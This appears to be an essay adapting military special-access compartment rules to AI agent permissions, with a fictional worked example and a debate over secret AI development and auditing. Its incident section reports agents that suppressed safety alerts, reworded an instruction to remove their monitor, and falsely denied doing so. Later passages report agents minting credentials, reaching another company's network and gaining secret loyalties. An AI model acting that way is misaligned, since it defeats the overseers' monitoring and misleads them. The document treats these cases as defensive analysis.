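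*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) calls for "the machine equivalent of personnel security." Parts of personnel security don't apply to an AI agent, since it has no debts or foreign relatives. The closest substitute for vetting is testing the model before deployment, but the results apply only to the version and tools tested.

### The October 2026 monitoring incidents

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine coding work inside the company had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehavior. The fullest account is *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

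On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service. A researcher had told it not to post messages there during the search. When the monitoring stalled, the agent concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent also warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received them.

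In the other case, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was adapting a program to match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to "as appropriate," and both agents treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI discovered the removal on October 6. When the user asked the agent directly, it denied removing anything.

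OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for either case. It suggested that the agents may have been persisting too hard with their tasks, and it plans to test whether they tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

The right design doesn't depend much on which explanation is correct, because in both cases an ordinary instruction about the task became permission to do something else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes information that may influence an agent's decisions from sources with authority to grant permission. By that standard, neither a ban on Slack messages nor a piece of reference code could authorize an agent to weaken a monitor. *Access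 Control for Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the rule as "No grant, no effect." It also proposes that when an agent delegates work, permissions may only shrink and obligations may only grow, which would have ruled out the phrase "as appropriate."

But an agent can misread these rules as easily as any others, so software outside the agent has to enforce them. If neither agent had been able to change the monitoring settings, their interpretations would have been harmless. The false denial is another reason to keep the log outside the agent and not rely on the agent's own account.

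OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, the reviewer that checks its internal coding agents, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to automatically shut down any category of work that lacks an adequate case for how it will be monitored. The automatic shutdown seems like the stronger measure, because Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security, and it may misapply its new, more specific instructions too. When engineers have a good reason to change a monitor, they can ask a person for a separate permission.

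### Seven features

This table gives a verdict on each SAP feature. The last column shows whether the verdict is supported by research on agents or inferred from how SAPs work.

| SAP feature | Does it suit agents? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination by a sponsor who already has access | Yes, if the sponsor is a person | Mostly inference |
| Approval by someone other than the sponsor | For standing rules and serious actions, but not every request | Research, in part |
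| Separate rights to know, plan and act | Yes for knowing and acting; planning is hard to separate | Research on knowing and acting; inference on planning |
| Inheritance down a tree | No | Research |
| Expiry and recertification | Yes, but in minutes instead of years | Research |
| One register of accesses | Yes, with a log of every use | Mostly inference |
| Overseers with access by right | Yes, though SAPs provide little of it | Inference |

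### Sponsors and approvers

The Department of Defense manual allows only people already in a program to nominate others, and nobody may nominate themselves. For agents, the same rule would make a named person responsible for each request. It would also stop people from using an agent to reach files they can't open themselves.

However, a sponsor should hand over only part of their own access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a programmer who connects an agent through a common type of access token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the programmer can reach, even though fixing one error in one repository requires almost none of this access.

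The ban on self-nomination matters even more for agents than for people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model created a new administrator credential from material that earlier agents had left behind. The case also shows that withholding a credential prevents its misuse only if the agent can't reach anything that makes credentials. This qualifies the claim in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) that a credential nobody issues can't be misused, however capable the agent.

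Agents that approve other agents need the same scrutiny. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to grant another agent access, and that an ordinary review of permissions can miss this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests explicit limits on which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that performs a task well may be a poor judge of another agent's trustworthiness.

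A separate human approver is a good safeguard but a slow one. Suppose an office runs 500 agents and each makes 40 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing these 20,000 requests would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, who would probably soon stop reading them. People should instead approve standing rules, which software applies to each task. *Empirical Evaluation* argues that this is feasible because an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. Nobody could work out permissions for each task of a human employee. But if a model helps to choose the permissions, a cleverly worded task might lead it to grant too many.

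A person should still decide on serious actions. *Access Control for Agentic AI* argues that an approval doesn't count if the approver can't understand it, and cites how poorly people understand permission requests on their phones. Zhou and Zhang describe a partial solution in which the user approves a standardized description of one operation, and a separate custodian carries out only the operation that matches. The custodian holds the passwords, so the agent never handles them.

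Approvers may also judge better if some information is withheld from them. *Artificial Organisations* compares compartments to peer review in which the reviewer doesn't know the author's name. An AI reviewer could likewise see the requested change and the relevant rule but not the requesting agent's arguments. The October agents persuaded themselves, but they might have had more trouble persuading such a reviewer.

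### Knowing, planning and acting

The Pentagon gives a military command permission in stages, first to know about a weapon, then to plan with it, and then to use it. Zhou and Zhang make similar distinctions for agents. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from company records needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside service for processing, share the draft with a reviewer and deliver the result.

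Planning is harder to turn into a separate right. A military planner can follow an order to leave the jammer out of a war plan, and colleagues can read the plan to check. Once a model has read about the jammer, the information may affect anything it writes, including a plan that never mentions the jammer. The practical solution is to control what the planning model reads, as FIDES and CaMeL do by keeping untrusted text away from it.

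Some plans for the same task need more access than others. An assistant could produce the same report by processing its records on the company's own machine or by sending them to an outside service. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends comparing the access that each adequate plan requires before granting any of it. SAP officials have less reason to do this because an engineer's job is fairly stable, whereas an agent may choose a new plan every time.

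### Why inheritance is a poor fit

Inherited access under the Department of Defense instruction saves paperwork, and few people will read everything their umbrella access covers. An AI agent could read it all in an afternoon, and an attacker who manipulated the agent could reach it all too. The saving in paperwork hardly matters for agents, because software can issue 30 narrow permissions as easily as one broad one.

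Access should narrow as agents pass work to one another. If Brandt's agent may read the decoy and jammer files and asks a subagent to check the decoy's dates, the subagent should get only the decoy file. Zhou and Zhang describe digital tokens that enforce this cryptographically, so that no subagent can widen the permission it receives.

Limits on quantity need more care because agents can start subagents. If an agent that may send ten emails starts 50 subagents with the same limit, the subagents can send 500. *Access Control for Agentic AI* therefore proposes that they all share one allowance. Agents can also combine permissions that look harmless separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, models in a cybersecurity test communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems and reached another company's network. Reviewing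 permissions one agent at a time could miss this kind of risk.

### Expiry and the register

People in a SAP reconfirm their questionnaire answers every year, but an agent's access can end with its task, perhaps after ten minutes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends limiting access in this way for sensitive systems, along with automatic revocation if the agent no longer meets the required standard of trust.

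Recertification should happen when an agent changes, as well as on a fixed schedule. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would tie an agent's authority to whether the evidence for its safety still applies. If developers tested an agent with read-only tools and later connected it to email, the old tests would no longer support its access. The same would be true after an update to the model. This is better than a yearly review alone, because a model may be replaced several times in a year.

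Withdrawing access is harder than letting it expire. Zhou and Zhang warn that a subagent can keep working after the main agent changes its plan, and that a stored result can remain available after the right to read its source has ended. In one system they describe, an agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as one independent chain of approval remains. This is convenient when a project ends, but if staff suspect that an attacker controls the agent, they need a way to revoke every chain at once.

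A register for agents could also show what each agent has read, which the Pentagon's register does not. Software could record every grant or refusal of access, every file read and every action, along with the person and exact model version responsible. Agents should be able to add entries to this log but never edit it. A complete log is a valuable target because it reveals which projects exist and who works on them, so its entries need security labels too.

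### A worked example

On January 10, 2028, the fictional QUIET HARBOR umbrella has no exceptions to inheritance yet. Brandt manages the PAYLOAD compartment and has access to both the decoy and the jammer. Brandt wants a short summary of both sea-trial schedules and wants to move the decoy's trial from March 6 to March 13.

Ford, another invented official, approves access to PAYLOAD. Ford has already approved a standing rule that lets an agent read both schedules for up to 30 minutes to write a summary for someone with access to both. Ford must also approve any change to a schedule. Software outside the agents makes every decision in this table except Ford's.

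| Time | Request | Decision | Log entry | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Agent 1 asks to read the decoy schedule | Granted under the standing rule | Brandt, agent, model version, file | 9:30, or on delivery of the summary |
| 9:00 | Agent 1 asks to read the jammer schedule | Granted under the same rule | Same details | Same |
| 9:04 | Agent 1 asks for the jammer's test results, because a note in the schedule says to attach them | Refused: a note in a file can't grant access | Request, source of the note, alert to Ford | None |
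| 9:05 | Agent 1 tries to change the decoy's date | Refused: it may only read | Attempted change | None |
| 9:06 | Agent 1 sends the summary to Brandt | Granted: Brandt may see both projects | Recipient; label "decoy and jammer" | Read access ends; software erases the agent's memory |
| 9:10 | Agent 2 asks to change the decoy's date as Brandt typed it | Held for Ford | Old date, new date, Brandt's name | Request lapses at 10:00 |
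| 9:20 | Ford approves and agent 2 makes the change | Granted once | Ford's name, both versions of the file | Ends on use |
| 9:21 | Agent 2 gets no confirmation and tries again | Refused: it has used its grant | Second attempt, result of the first | None |

Brandt needs two agents because of the "no write down" rule. Agent 1 has read the jammer schedule, so anything it writes in the decoy file could reveal jammer information to people with access only to the decoy. Agent 2 never sees the jammer schedule or the summary and works only from Brandt's typed request. If Costa, the hull chemist, asked for the summary, the software would refuse because Costa has access to neither project.

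Ford could still approve the wrong date without reading it, and Brandt could still type a jammer secret into the decoy file by hand. The labels could also be missing. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) includes a test question in which an analyst with a Secret clearance asks an AI assistant to summarize a briefing that has some unmarked lines. The correct response is to propose tentative markings from the surrounding text, the classification guide and similar documents. Two of the wrong answers could give the analyst Top Secret material. Users of the paper's method then ask which permissions would let an AI system act on each wrong answer. In Brandt's case, an agent could suggest labels but not apply them, and the software would treat an unmarked line as restricted to both projects until a person decided on its label.

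### The dispute over secret AI development

Permissions like these restrict what one agent may see and do. AI companies also have to decide how many people may know what they are building, and the case for using compartments for that purpose is more contested.

The best argument for tighter access is the risk of theft. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recall that Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it leaked onto the forum 4chan within a week of the announcement. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also leaked, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes clearance-like systems and a strict need-to-know rule inside AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sorts staff into five levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level.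 Only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive area without an escort, and they must work in pairs. According to the standard, companies may need the government's help to vet people well enough.

The other argument concerns misuse. A question about viral proteins may come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, and its wording doesn't show which. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into several innocent ones. Wybitul proposes that software should sort a model's answers into risk categories and then check who is asking. Most answers would need no verification, but those on advanced biology, chemistry or cybersecurity would require confirmation that the user belongs to a recognized institution. The software would still refuse clearly harmful requests.

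Wybitul suggests sorting the answers by training small expert modules inside the model, each with a gate that opens when the model draws on that module's specialty. An open gate would trigger the check on the user. Nobody has shown that this works in large models, but ordinary filters could sort the answers in the meantime. The scheme would also raise privacy concerns and could shut out capable researchers who lack institutional backing.

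Wybitul's proposal doesn't require secret development, because the public would know the categories and the requirements for each. It supports limiting who may use a dangerous ability but gives no reason to hide that the ability exists.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret AGI project would have few experts to judge whether the system was under control, and would give a handful of people great power without the public's knowledge. AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

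*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how companies use models before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A company could use its best system for AI research, where a model with hidden aims might gain resources and influence over its successors. The company might also gain power without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence of how companies were using their models internally. The October incidents inside OpenAI make part of the concern more concrete.

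A coup would be an even worse outcome. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems that obey, that someone could build secret loyalties into those systems, and that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful AI abilities. Compartments could make all of this easier to hide. A soldier can at least recognize an unlawful order, but an agent that handles one small step of a plot may have no information that would reveal the plot.

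In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, examines the government's use of AI in national security. AI systems are hard to understand and national security agencies work in secret, so an overseer may have to get access to a classified program and then work out why a model inside it gave a particular answer. Logs would help with part of this, since they could record an agent's actions more completely than any human employee's, but an overseer could not tell from a log of the files an agent opened why it recommended a target.

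Supporters of secrecy could answer that open development helps thieves and encourages rivals to race. That is a good reason to protect weights and training methods, but a much weaker reason to hide test results, serious incidents or a company's internal use of a powerful system. Announcing a new ability might spur competitors but wouldn't reveal how to build it, just as guessing that a stealth fighter existed did not reveal the F-117's design. Stix and colleagues accept this kind of distinction. They recommend tiered access for staff, possibly with security clearances, but also want companies to share information about capabilities, evaluations and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before using a system internally.

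### Letting auditors in

Outsiders need enough access to check what a company tells them. A company could let auditors send questions to a model over the internet, which keeps the weights safe. Volkov and colleagues consider this too weak, because auditors who see only the model's answers can easily miss hidden flaws and can hardly study its inner workings. Auditors searching for secret loyalties would probably need access to those inner workings.

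Volkov and colleagues propose secure rooms like those that intelligence agencies use. Auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the door, then work freely with the full model inside. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with no USB or printer ports, which would leave only a screen and keyboard. Volkov and colleagues don't estimate the cost or how much the inconvenience would slow auditors down.

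These rooms should protect weights better than they protect training methods, which an auditor could remember. The Department of Defense directive partly addresses this problem with a process for auditors that limits what they have to be told. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties in a model may need its weights but not the method that made training cheaper.

A secure room helps auditors only if they are allowed in. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, did separate work on the Hugging Face incident, but a company that welcomes scrutiny after one incident may refuse it after the next. SAPs are a poor model for guaranteeing access, because even the inspector general's staff and the GAO depend on the Pentagon to let them in. Congress's rules for waived programs and blocked inspector general inquiries are better precedents, because they require the secretary of defense to tell at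 least some members of Congress about both.

An AI company's auditors could have similar protection. A law or a binding charter would name the auditing organizations and entitle them to see logs, test results and, in a secure room, the model weights. The company could check the auditors' identity, record their visits and suspend someone who leaked, but it could not end the audit. Any suspension would be reported automatically to the outside body that appointed the auditor, and a replacement would take over within a few days. The two oversight bodies that Stix and colleagues propose could manage daily decisions. But the proposal is addressed to the companies, and a board that a company sets up for itself would have some of the weaknesses of the Pentagon's own committees.

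Auditors with broad access would also attract spies, so these auditors should have read-only access, work in pairs on the most sensitive material, and leave a record of every file they open. They also need some power to act on what they find, which the A-12's cost analysts lacked. For example, an auditor who discovered that agents had switched off a monitor could suspend those agents' permissions until someone outside the project reviewed the case.
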